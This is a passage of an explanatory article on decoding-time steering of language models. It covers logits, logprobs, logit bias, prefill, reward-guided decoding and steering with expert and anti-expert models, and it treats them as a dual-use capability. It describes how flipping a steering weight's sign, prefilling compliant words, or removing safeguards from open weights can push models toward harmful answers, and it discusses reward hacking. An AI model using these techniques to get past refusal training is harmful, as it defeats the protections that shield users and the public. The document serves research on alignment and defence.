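# Decoding-time steering as a dual-use capability: what exposed logits, log-probabilities and weights allow

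## How a language model picks its next token, and what outsiders can see and change

Decoding-time steering changes what a language model writes by adjusting the probabilities of its next words during generation, while the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed. Researchers use it to make models more helpful or less harmful without the expense of retraining. The same method can also draw out answers that a developer trained the model to refuse, which makes it a dual-use capability. What an outsider can do with it depends on how much the developer exposes. Some developers show only the finished text, others also show some of the probabilities behind it, and a few publish the whole model.

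### From context to token

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but words in other languages break into more pieces. For example, the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss, two models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025.

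A language model generates text one token at a time. Its input, called the context, consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's prompt and whatever the model has written so far. The network condenses the context into a list of numbers (2,880 of them in gpt-oss), and a last layer turns that list into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and starts again. In the textbook's running example, the context "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44. Once "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. Because every token becomes part of the input for the next, changing one early token can change the rest of the answer.

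Softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

probability of token *i* = exp(logit *i*) ÷ sum of exp(logit *j*) over all tokens *j*

Suppose a model had only three tokens to choose from after "The sky today is", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities in the second row of the table. The lower rows show the results when a user alters the calculation.

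| | blue | grey | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Log-probability | −0.41 | −1.41 | −2.41 |
| Probability at temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Probability at temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Probability with a bias of +2 on "green" | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Probability with a bias of −100 on "blue" | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to 1.01.)

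A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a probability. In the table, each logprob equals its token's logit minus 2.41, so the gaps between tokens are the same in both rows. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) describe this geometrically in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, where softmax maps all logit lists that differ by a constant to the same distribution. A complete list of logprobs is therefore as useful for steering as the logits.

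Temperature divides every logit by the same number before softmax. Low values sharpen the distribution and high values flatten it, but the ranking stays the same, so "green" remains behind "blue" at any temperature. A logit bias adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens. Unlike temperature, it can change the ranking, so it can steer the model toward particular tokens. Adding *b* to one token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by exp(*b*). The +2 in the table therefore multiplies the odds of "green" against "blue" by about 7.4, which makes the two tokens equally likely.

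Two other settings, top-k and top-p, remove the least likely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, while top-p keeps the likeliest tokens up to a chosen share of the probability. With that share set to 0.9, top-p would remove "green" from the example. Developers need such sampling parameters because the two simpler methods work badly. Always taking the likeliest token gives generic, repetitive text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. Drawing from the full distribution regularly spoils sentences, because odd tokens are each improbable but so numerous that some get picked.

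### What training does to the probabilities

Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model gives a high probability to each next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in its training data. Instruction training then continues the process on requests paired with suitable responses. In a further stage, preference alignment, the developer uses pairs of continuations, one marked as accepted and one as rejected, to train the model to produce the accepted kind. The textbook's example is a question about embezzling money, where the accepted continuation is a refusal. Developers also train refusals more directly. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of content and to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. A model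 that has gone through these later stages is called an aligned model.

Training makes a model refuse by changing its weights, not by adding a separate refusal component. The new weights change the logits, so after a harmful request, the tokens that open a refusal score much higher than the others. The other tokens remain in the vocabulary, and softmax gives each of them some probability, however small, because an exponential is never zero. Later arithmetic can therefore change the probability of a refusal.

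### Seven levels of access

People who audit AI systems usually sort access into three grades. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the system, such as sampling probabilities, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights and the ability to train the model further (fine-tuning). The boundaries between the grades are not settled. That paper classes fine-tuning as a white-box technique, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. It also classes control of the sampling settings as grey-box, though commercial APIs (the interfaces through which programs send requests to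 a model) have long offered some of that control to any paying customer. The grades are too coarse for analysing steering, so it helps to consider separately each thing a provider can expose.

| Level | What the user can read | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The finished text | The prompt |
| Sampling parameters | The finished text | How widely the draw ranges over the model's own probabilities |
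| Prefill | The finished text | The opening words of the model's answer |
| Top-k logprobs | Also the log-probabilities of the *k* likeliest tokens at each position | Nothing further |
| Logit bias | Nothing further | The logits of chosen tokens, by an amount fixed for each request |
| Full logits | The score of every token in the vocabulary | The choice of each token, if the API lets the user send the lengthened text back |
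| Open weights | Every parameter and every intermediate result | Everything, including the weights |

Text output alone is enough for ordinary use, such as asking questions or drafting letters, and auditors can still run test sets and hand-written attacks with it. Users can also estimate the hidden probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), which proposes a way of evaluating models from their token probabilities, mentions repeated sampling as a fallback for closed models. This takes many queries, whereas a single pass is enough when logprobs are available.

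Sampling parameters let a user change how tokens are chosen, but they don't reveal anything beyond the generated text. OpenAI's API reference *Create chat completion* allows temperatures from 0 to 2 and recommends low ones for focused output, which suits a business extracting the same fields from every invoice. It also warns that parameter support differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Without access to these settings, outside evaluators may be unable to check a developer's reported results.

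Prefill changes the context but not the logit arithmetic. The user writes the first words of the answer, the software places them where the model's own words would go, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends the technique for skipping preambles and for keeping a role-played character consistent. An opening brace, for example, makes the model start directly with a JSON data object, which another program can parse. The guide describes older models. According to a changelog from the software vendor Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and its successors do not accept prefill.

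Top-k logprobs show the user the most likely tokens at each position, including ones the model did not choose. OpenAI's reference sets the maximum at 20 tokens per position, for models that support the option. The standard legitimate use is classification with a measure of confidence. For example, a user can ask whether a review is positive or negative and compare the probabilities of the two words. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) uses the same method for an audit. It asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 120 cases whether the context supported a proposed action, then removed the parts of the context that should not have counted and measured how much the gap between the logprobs of "yes" and "no" changed. The other closed services it tried either rejected requests for logprobs or returned no usable ones. Even the two GPT models returned only some of the tokens,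 and for one wording of the question the study had to drop five GPT-4o-mini results because "yes" or "no" was not among them.

Logit bias is the first level of access that lets a user change the probability of a particular token. OpenAI accepts values from −100, which effectively bans a token, to 100, which effectively makes it the only choice. In March 2024, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a request to OpenAI could bias at most 300 tokens. Besides banning unwanted words, users can apply logit bias to obtain the logprobs of tokens they choose. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), which tested how well models reason about what people think other people think, used it to score fixed candidate answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study gave each candidate a bias of 100 so that it would appear in the response with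 its logprob. Because the bias was equal, the candidates' odds relative to one another did not change. This step was unnecessary for Google's models, because their scoring interface accepted a list of tokens and returned the logprobs.

*Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) calls token probabilities "read access" to the distribution and logit bias "write access". Providers can grant one without the other, so levels of access can be ranked only roughly. Of the five commercial models the paper lists, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's PaLM 2 offered both a logit bias and the top five probabilities, and two of Anthropic's Claude models offered neither. Finlayson and colleagues showed that a user with both can rebuild the complete distribution by using the bias to lift each token in the vocabulary into the visible top five.

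Full logits would make that work unnecessary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reported no known production model that returned them in March 2024. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers withhold full outputs because they are large and expensive to send, and because they make it easier to train a copy of the model (distillation) or work out proprietary details. One legitimate use of full logits is grammar-constrained decoding, in which a program works out at each step which tokens would keep the text valid in a formal language and discards the rest. OpenAI's Structured Outputs option gives users part of this benefit without showing them any scores, by ensuring that a reply matches a data format they supply.

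At the last level of access, the user downloads the model. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. OpenAI says such models could matter in global health, where privacy and cost can rule out a remote service.

### What a download includes and what it leaves behind

Open weights give the user every level of access above them in the table because the loop runs on the user's own machine. The logits are an array in that machine's memory. The user can print them, add to them, change the temperature or start the answer with any words, and no provider can switch these options off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes audit grades as cumulative in the same way, with white-box access including grey-box and grey-box including black-box. But deep access does not always require a download. Casper and colleagues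 describe de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run arbitrary processes on a model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. The provider keeps the model on its servers and can end the access.

The provider's filters are separate programs from the model, so downloading the weights does not include them. An input filter checks a prompt before the model processes it, and an output filter checks the text before the user receives it. OpenAI's API reference, for instance, lists an optional moderation setting that can score or block prompts and responses. Such a filter also covers steered text, because it examines the words regardless of how the software chose them. Someone running a downloaded model can install a similar filter or leave it out. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into its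 own services, and it acknowledges that after release it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access.

A model's refusal training is in its weights, so a user who downloads them gets that training too and can modify it directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and lists fine-tuning and deleting protective code among the methods. It adds that malicious actors may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where the provider's controls and monitoring make such flaws harder to discover.

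Decoding-time steering works without that retraining, by adding numbers to the logits. These numbers can come from the user's own list, from a reward model that scores possible continuations for a quality such as harmlessness, or from a comparison between two language models. Reversing their sign steers the model in the opposite direction. This raises the question of which levels of access let an outsider steer a model, and towards what.

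## Guiding a model with a reward while it writes

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers train it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, like those used in preference alignment, until it scores the accepted ones higher. They then usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to change the language model's weights so that it produces higher-scoring answers. Reward guidance skips that step and adds the reward to the logits.

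### The reward-tilted distribution

RLHF and reward guidance have the same goal. Maximising the reward alone would be a mistake, because the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward model had overrated it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. They measure the move with KL divergence. If *p*(*y*) is the original probability of an answer *y* and *q*(*y*) its new probability, the KL divergence is the average of log(*q*(*y*) ÷ *p*(*y*)) over answers drawn from *q*. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The goal is then to find the *q* that maximises

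expected reward − (1/*w*) × KL divergence of *q* from *p*

The steering weight *w* sets how cheap it is to depart from the original model. (Many papers write β for 1/*w*.) The solution is

*q*\*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × exp(*w* × *r*(*y*)) ÷ *Z*

where *r*(*y*) is the reward and *Z* is the sum of *p*(*y*) × exp(*w* × *r*(*y*)) over all possible answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The proof takes only a few lines, and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give it in full. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = (1/*w*) × [log(*q*\*(*y*) ÷ *p*(*y*)) + log *Z*]. Putting this in place of the reward turns the goal, for any *q* at all, into

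(1/*w*) × log *Z* − (1/*w*) × KL divergence of *q* from *q*\*

The first term does not depend on *q*. The second subtracts a quantity that is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *q*\*, so *q*\* scores higher than every alternative. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal for the formula.

Suppose a model can give only three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With *w* = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the third row of the table.

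| | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Original probability (*w* = 0) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| *w* = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| *w* = 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 1.85 |
| *w* = −1 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The row for *w* = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.30 from the original, so it scores 1.06 − 0.30, which is about 0.77 when calculated from the unrounded values. Leaving the model alone scores 0.50. Always answering C gets the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence is 2.30, so it scores −0.30.

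With *w* = −1, the same arithmetic pushes the model toward the answers with the lowest reward. This also exactly solves the problem of minimising the reward under the same penalty. A user can get the same result by keeping *w* positive and multiplying every reward by −1. If the reward measures harmlessness, the third row describes a safer model and the last row a more harmful one, and whoever sets *w* chooses between them.

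### From whole answers to single tokens

The derivation applies to whole answers because that is what the reward model scores, but the software has to adjust the probabilities of each token before the rest of the answer exists. Summing the formula over every possible ending gives the exact rule for the next token: multiply its original probability by the average of exp(*w* × final reward) over all the ways the original model might finish the answer from there, then rescale. Nobody can compute that average directly because, as Rashid and colleagues point out, the number of endings grows exponentially with their length. The vocabulary of gpt-oss allows about 10<sup>53</sup> possible ten-token continuations.

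Scoring a half-finished answer directly with a reward model is simple, but unreliable if the reward model was trained only on complete answers. An answer that opens with "Many people believe the Earth is flat" may go on to correct the belief or endorse it, and such a reward model has not been trained to judge which is more likely. Rashid and colleagues prove that training on complete answers constrains only the scores of complete answers, so the scores of unfinished ones can take any value. In their extreme example, a reward model gives zero to every unfinished text and the correct reward at the last token. It would pass every test on complete answers, but steering with it would affect only the last token.

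The software needs an estimate of future reward. A value function gives the expected final reward for any unfinished answer if the original model continued from that point. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, prove that the best rule for maximizing value minus a KL penalty at each token is to multiply the token's original probability by exp(*w* × value).

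This rule is close to the exact rule for whole answers but treats uncertainty differently. Suppose one token leads to a final reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and another always leads to 2. Both have an expected reward of 2, so the value rule treats them alike. The exact rule averages the exponentials of the rewards, and with *w* = 1 it favours the first token by a factor of almost four. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level goal is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF.

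### The methods of 2023 and 2024

At each step, *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes the language model's *k* most likely tokens, appends each to the text so far and scores the results with an ordinary reward model. It adds the reward, multiplied by a weight *w*, to the language model's own score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. A variant draws at random from the adjusted probabilities.

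The ARGS paper tested the method on LLaMA-7B using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between answers, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% compared with always choosing the most likely token. This is weak evidence by itself, because the same reward model both steered the model and scored its answers. GPT-4, used as a separate judge on 300 prompts, rated the steered answer as good as or better than the unsteered one 64.33% of the time, counting ties as successes. That rate fell to 54.33% against top-k sampling and 55.33% against top-p, so the gain over an ordinary model with sensible settings was small.

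A few months earlier, Mudgal and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, had introduced Controlled Decoding, which trains a separate model to estimate the value function instead of taking the shortcut. They trained this value model in two ways. In the first, adapted from an earlier method named FUDGE, the original model writes complete answers, a reward model scores them, and the value model learns to predict each final score from every opening portion of the answer. The second, CD-Q, uses the relationship between successive values. The value of an unfinished answer must equal the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the original model's probabilities, and CD-Q trains the value model to match this average. The reward model scores only finished answers.

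When the reward was the length of the answer, token-by-token steering of the smallest PaLM 2 model did better than models retrained for the purpose. It did little to improve helpfulness and harmlessness, probably because the value models were too inaccurate. On test pairs, they picked the answer that people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from and 50% for guessing.

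Steering in blocks worked better. The model writes several candidate continuations of, say, 32 tokens, and the software keeps the one with the highest value before moving on. With six candidates per block, this matched the results of drawing 50 complete answers and keeping the longest. It also substantially improved helpfulness and harmlessness, though not as much as choosing among complete answers did.

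Two further experiments are relevant to misuse. In the first, the value models worked on two larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, so a steering signal does not have to come from the model it steers. In the second, the team added a negative length reward during decoding, because steering for helpfulness and harmlessness had made the answers longer and they wanted to keep them at their old length. The purpose was benign, but the method required no training and used the same change of sign as the last row of the table.

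*GenARM*, by Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), builds the reward model as a language model. Such an autoregressive reward model gives a log-probability to every possible next token, and the reward for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Training uses the same pairs of answers as before and adjusts the sums until preferred answers have the higher ones. In one example, a reward model trained for harmlessness gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" in advice on dealing with people who disagree, and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel". The steering rule is then

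new probability of a token ∝ original probability × (reward model's probability)<sup>*w*</sup>

A sum of log-probabilities can never be positive, but this doesn't limit the preferences a reward can express, because only the differences between answers to the same prompt matter. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor *q*\*, and Xu and colleagues prove that a suitable constant turns any reward into a log-probability. The proof concerns distributions over whole answers, whereas the software must rescale the probabilities at every token, which remains an approximation.

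The approximation worked well. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, GenARM won 48% and lost 45% against a model retrained on the same preferences by direct preference optimisation (DPO). ARGS won only 24% and lost 71% against the same retrained model. Steering a 70-billion-parameter language model, Tulu 2, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model achieved more than 70% of the improvement gained by retraining the large model. This saves a developer most of the cost of alignment, and it lets someone who can only afford to train a small model change how a much larger one behaves.

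Several autoregressive reward models can steer a model at once, each with its own weight. Xu and colleagues used one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and varied the weights from helpfulness alone to harmlessness alone. When asked how to post a tweet that appears to come from the president, a model trained only for helpfulness explained how to do it, and one trained only for harmlessness refused. With equal weights, GenARM warned against impersonation and suggested a parody account. The user can set the weights for each request, and one setting in the experiment gave harmlessness a weight of zero.

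### What the steering costs

These methods all avoid retraining the language model, but they add computation to every answer. ARGS runs the reward model once per candidate at every token. Khanov and colleagues found that an answer took 1.9 times as long with ten candidates and small reward models. The relative increase depends mainly on the size of the reward model compared with the language model. Rashid and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates with the same reward model adds 4.3 times the computation of a small language model (GPT-2 Large) but only 0.47 times that of Llama 2 7B, which is about 20 times larger than the reward model.

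An autoregressive reward model runs once per token, however many candidates it scores. Xu and colleagues timed several methods generating 128 tokens, with 7-billion-parameter models as both the language model and the reward model. GenARM took 7.28 seconds and ARGS took 7.74. Transfer-Q, which writes a short continuation for each of ten candidates before scoring it, took 130.53 seconds. Generating continuations to estimate future reward is therefore possible, but too slow for most uses.

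Rashid and colleagues proposed a simple fix for ARGS. They also train the reward model on the beginnings of answers, giving each beginning the label of its complete answer. On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised the average reward from 1.57 to 2.36, close to the 2.41 of a model retrained by reinforcement learning. On dialogues, the average rose from −0.97 to −0.88, well within the margin of error. The inherited labels are the weak point, because a bad answer can begin well and two answers with the same first ten words may have opposite labels.

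### Work in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly refined the reward signal. *PARM* (2025) replaced GenARM's separate reward models with a single one and mixed parts of its parameters according to how the user weighted the objectives. *UniARM* (2026) also used one model to cover several objectives.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) revisits how the value function is trained. It criticizes methods that push the prediction for every partial answer toward the one final reward that answer happened to get, because the value is an average over many possible endings. It instead requires only that the predictions, taken together over the whole answer, match the final reward. The criticism is strongest when data are scarce. Mudgal and colleagues had proved that the older training method converges properly when the answers come from the original model, because random differences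 between endings average out. But they also found its predictions much noisier than those of CD-Q.

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, deals with the choice of weights. Developers usually balance helpfulness against safety by trying out numbers. LARA starts from a limit instead. One model gives each answer a reward *r* for helpfulness, another gives it a cost *c* for harmfulness, and the developer sets a budget that the average cost may not exceed. The standard mathematical technique for such problems, due to Lagrange, converts the limit into a price λ for each unit of cost. The score for an answer becomes

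*r* − λ × *c*

and the solution is the reward-tilted distribution with this score in place of the reward. Only λ remains to be found. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost under the tilted distribution never rises as λ rises, so a computer can find the right price by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

The calibration needed only 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. To choose a cautious value, the team repeated the search on 10,000 random resamplings of these data, which took about two minutes. The table gives the prices for Llama 3.2 3B at different budgets, where a lower budget means a stricter limit. These prices apply to choosing the best of 20 complete answers.

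| Budget for average cost | Price λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none exists | |

At the loosest cost limit, the model was already safe enough and the penalty was zero. The penalty rose sharply near a limit of −4.50, and at −5.00 no penalty was large enough. Steering can only redistribute probability among answers the original model can write, and this model did not write enough answers with a cost that low.

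The budget limits only an average, so a model can stay within it despite a few severe failures if most of its answers are harmless. The guarantee also holds only for methods that score complete answers. Chittepu and colleagues call LARA a heuristic when it is used inside a token-by-token method, because those methods do not sample from the exact distribution.

In their tests, the token-by-token methods ARGS, Rashid and colleagues' repaired version of it, and CD-Q all made answers safer but less helpful than the unsteered model's, according to independent reward and cost models. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated CD-Q more favourably, with harmlessness improving steadily as λ rose. The two kinds of judge disagreed partly because GPT-4o-mini tended to give an answer similar marks for helpfulness and harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73 against 0.13 for the reward and cost models. Both rated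 a model retrained with Safe RLHF, the training method from which LARA takes its goal, above every steering method.

LARA's calibration considers only values of zero or more for λ, the weight on its penalty for harm. The decoding software doesn't enforce this limit, and a negative λ would raise the scores of harmful answers.

### When a flawed reward is pushed hard

A reward model only approximates human judgement. The one in ARGS had 74.58% accuracy on held-out pairs, so it misranked about one pair in four. These errors have a limited effect when *w* is small, because the original probabilities still dominate, but the effect increases as *w* grows.

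*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this goes wrong. The first is over-steering, where the text degenerates and even the reward falls. Khanov and colleagues had already seen this in ARGS: the average reward rose with *w* up to a point and then declined, and the answers drifted away from their prompts. Xu and colleagues found that ARGS often produced gibberish in longer answers. Developers can at least notice over-steering easily, because their own measurements get worse.

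Reward hacking is harder to notice because the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Wang and colleagues ran ARGS on Qwen3-8B at four strengths and had GPT-4 compare the answers with the unsteered model's. At the lowest strength, nothing went wrong. At higher strengths, the average reward kept rising, but GPT-4 rated fewer than 40% of the steered answers as good as or better than the unsteered ones.

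A tight cap on the reward eliminated the reward hacking at all the strengths tested. If every token's reward lies between zero and a limit *B*, steering can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most exp(*w* × *B*), however badly the reward model errs. But a plain cap also gives all good answers the same maximum reward, so steering can't favor the best of them. In one of the team's comparisons, capping lowered the average reward of Controlled Decoding from 3.10 to 2.96, about the same as with no steering.

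Wang and colleagues therefore reshape the reward within the cap. They observe that a reward matching the user's actual values can be too weak to overcome a biased model. If a model gives a slanted answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with 0.1, and the user values them at 1 and 2, then steering with *w* = 1 raises the neutral answer's probability only to 0.23. Exaggerating the rewards to 0 and 3 raises it to 0.69. They prove that the best reward under a cap gives the maximum to every answer above a certain threshold and zero to every answer below it, though in practice they smooth the step. GPT-4 rated the answers steered this way at least as good as those from the ordinary versions of ARGS and Controlled Decoding in 66.83% of comparisons on average.

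The same experiments suggest that results do not carry over easily from one model to another. Controlled Decoding failed on Llama 3 8B. With one reward model, it made the answers worse even at low strengths. With a second, it raised the average reward by at most 0.06, which the team regards as noise, and doubling the training data did not help. Much of the literature reports success on a few small models, so a developer has to test a steering method again on each new model and reward.

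The original model's abilities also limit reward guidance. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, argue that methods which search among the model's own likely continuations cannot find good answers that the model rarely produces. They tested this with prefill, starting the model's answers to harmful requests with compliant words. A judge ruled that Llama 3.1 8B then answered 54.0% of the harmful requests. ARGS reduced this attack success rate to 43.1%, and choosing the best of 64 complete answers reduced it to 34.3%, so both were useful defences but many attacks still worked. Both also refused fewer harmless requests than the unsteered model, so the extra safety did not come from general caution.

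Lin and Zhang propose intervening less often but more forcefully. Their software intervenes only where the model is uncertain, meaning that probability is spread widely over many tokens. There it uses the reward model's gradients (the direction in which a small change would raise the reward fastest) to select a token and inserts it, even if the language model was very unlikely to choose it. The language model then continues from the inserted token.

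### What a user must control

To steer in any of these ways, a user needs a reward, control of *w*, and some influence over which tokens enter the text. A reward is fairly easy to obtain because researchers publish reward models, and Wang and colleagues downloaded theirs. The other two depend on the access the provider grants.

A user who sees only finished text and can set only sampling parameters cannot steer a model token by token, because those parameters do not change how the model ranks tokens. ARGS needs the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and a way to make the model continue from the chosen one. Ten candidate tokens are enough. When Wang and colleagues doubled the number to 20, answers took almost twice as long and the average reward did not rise. An API that returned the top 20 logprobs and accepted prefill would therefore provide what the method requires, though the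 user would have to send a separate request for every token.

GenARM has stricter requirements because its formula multiplies two probabilities for each token. The user must see the complete distribution, and the reward model must share the language model's vocabulary. Reversing its direction is also less straightforward than the three-answer example suggests, because an autoregressive reward model gives extremely low log-probabilities to nonsense as well as to harmful words, and a negative *w* would favour both.

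Steering in blocks, by contrast, can work without probabilities. The user samples several continuations of an unfinished answer, scores them privately and sends the best one back as the start of the next request. This requires only text output and prefill, so reward guidance is still possible when a provider hides its logprobs but accepts prefill.

With open weights, no such restrictions apply, and the user can set *w* to any value. A provider that runs the reward model on its own servers can keep *w* fixed and use the method purely as a safeguard. A user without a suitable reward model can still get a steering signal by comparing the probabilities of two language models.

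## Steering a large model with two small ones

Further training changes the probability a model gives to every token. A user who has copies of a small model from before and after such training can measure the change at each step and add it to the logits of a much larger model. The larger model then behaves roughly as if it had received the same training. Researchers first used this method to reduce toxic text, and later to make large base models follow instructions. In 2024, another team used it to make large aligned models answer harmful requests.

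### The model-difference formula

The software runs three models on the same text: the large model, a small model that has the wanted behaviour (the expert) and a small model that lacks it (the anti-expert). For every token in the vocabulary, it calculates

new logit = large model's logit + *w* × (expert's logit − anti-expert's logit)

and then applies softmax as usual. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, introduced the formula in this form. Written with probabilities, it becomes

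new probability ∝ large model's probability × (expert's probability ÷ anti-expert's probability)<sup>*w*</sup>

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The table shows this example with invented probabilities for three possible next tokens and *w* = 1.

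| | "Paris" | "Beijing" | "1955" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Small tuned model (expert) | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Small base model (anti-expert) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Expert ÷ anti-expert | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Large model after steering | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The large base model gives the right city a much higher probability than the wrong one, but it often answers with the year of birth instead. The small tuned model nearly always answers with a place, but usually the wrong one. Dividing the small tuned model's probabilities by the small base model's isolates the effect of the tuning, which raises places relative to years but doesn't favour either city. The steered model therefore combines the large model's factual accuracy with the effect of the small model's tuning.

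This is a form of reward guidance in which the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's. Mitchell and colleagues point out that any fine-tuned model is exactly its own base model tilted by this reward. If the large model and the anti-expert were the same and *w* were 1, their probabilities would cancel and leave the expert. With models of different sizes, steering token by token is only an approximation, as it is in GenARM.

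A pair of models is easier to run in reverse than GenARM's single reward model because both small models give nonsense a very low probability, and dividing one probability by the other cancels much of that effect. The ratio can still be erratic for very unlikely tokens, so Liu, Sap and colleagues discard the large model's least likely tokens before adding the difference. Steering then cannot bring those tokens back.

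### Reducing toxic text

In their main test, Liu, Sap and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned the anti-expert on online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless openings. Unsteered GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the openings, and steering reduced this to 12.8%, compared with 21.7% for the best earlier method. The figure for the non-toxic expert alone was 46.4%, so most of the reduction came from the contrast with the toxic model.

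Steering made the text somewhat less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from 25.5 to 32.4. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity, and the team acknowledges that such classifiers overestimate it in text that mentions minorities. Human raters saw a smaller benefit. When they compared single continuations, they picked the steered one as less toxic only 10% more often than the unsteered one. Many pairs probably contained nothing toxic, which would make the difference look smaller.

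The method needed only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics processor to match the strongest earlier method. It also worked on GPT-3 Ada, a closed model, without access to the weights or the complete logits. OpenAI's API at the time returned the logprobs of the 100 most likely tokens, and by reweighting those the team reduced the same measure of toxicity from 51.5% to 11.1%.

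A second experiment steered GPT-2 in both directions with one pair of small models, one fine-tuned on positive film reviews and the other on negative ones. Unsteered GPT-2 continued a set of neutral openings positively half the time. With *w* = 3.2 it did so 94% of the time, and with *w* = −3.2 only 4%. Steering was harder when the opening already favored the opposite sentiment. For openings that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, the positive share rose to only 36%. The paper's ethics statement acknowledges the dual use and gives the automatic generation of hateful text as an example.

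### Giving a large model a small model's training

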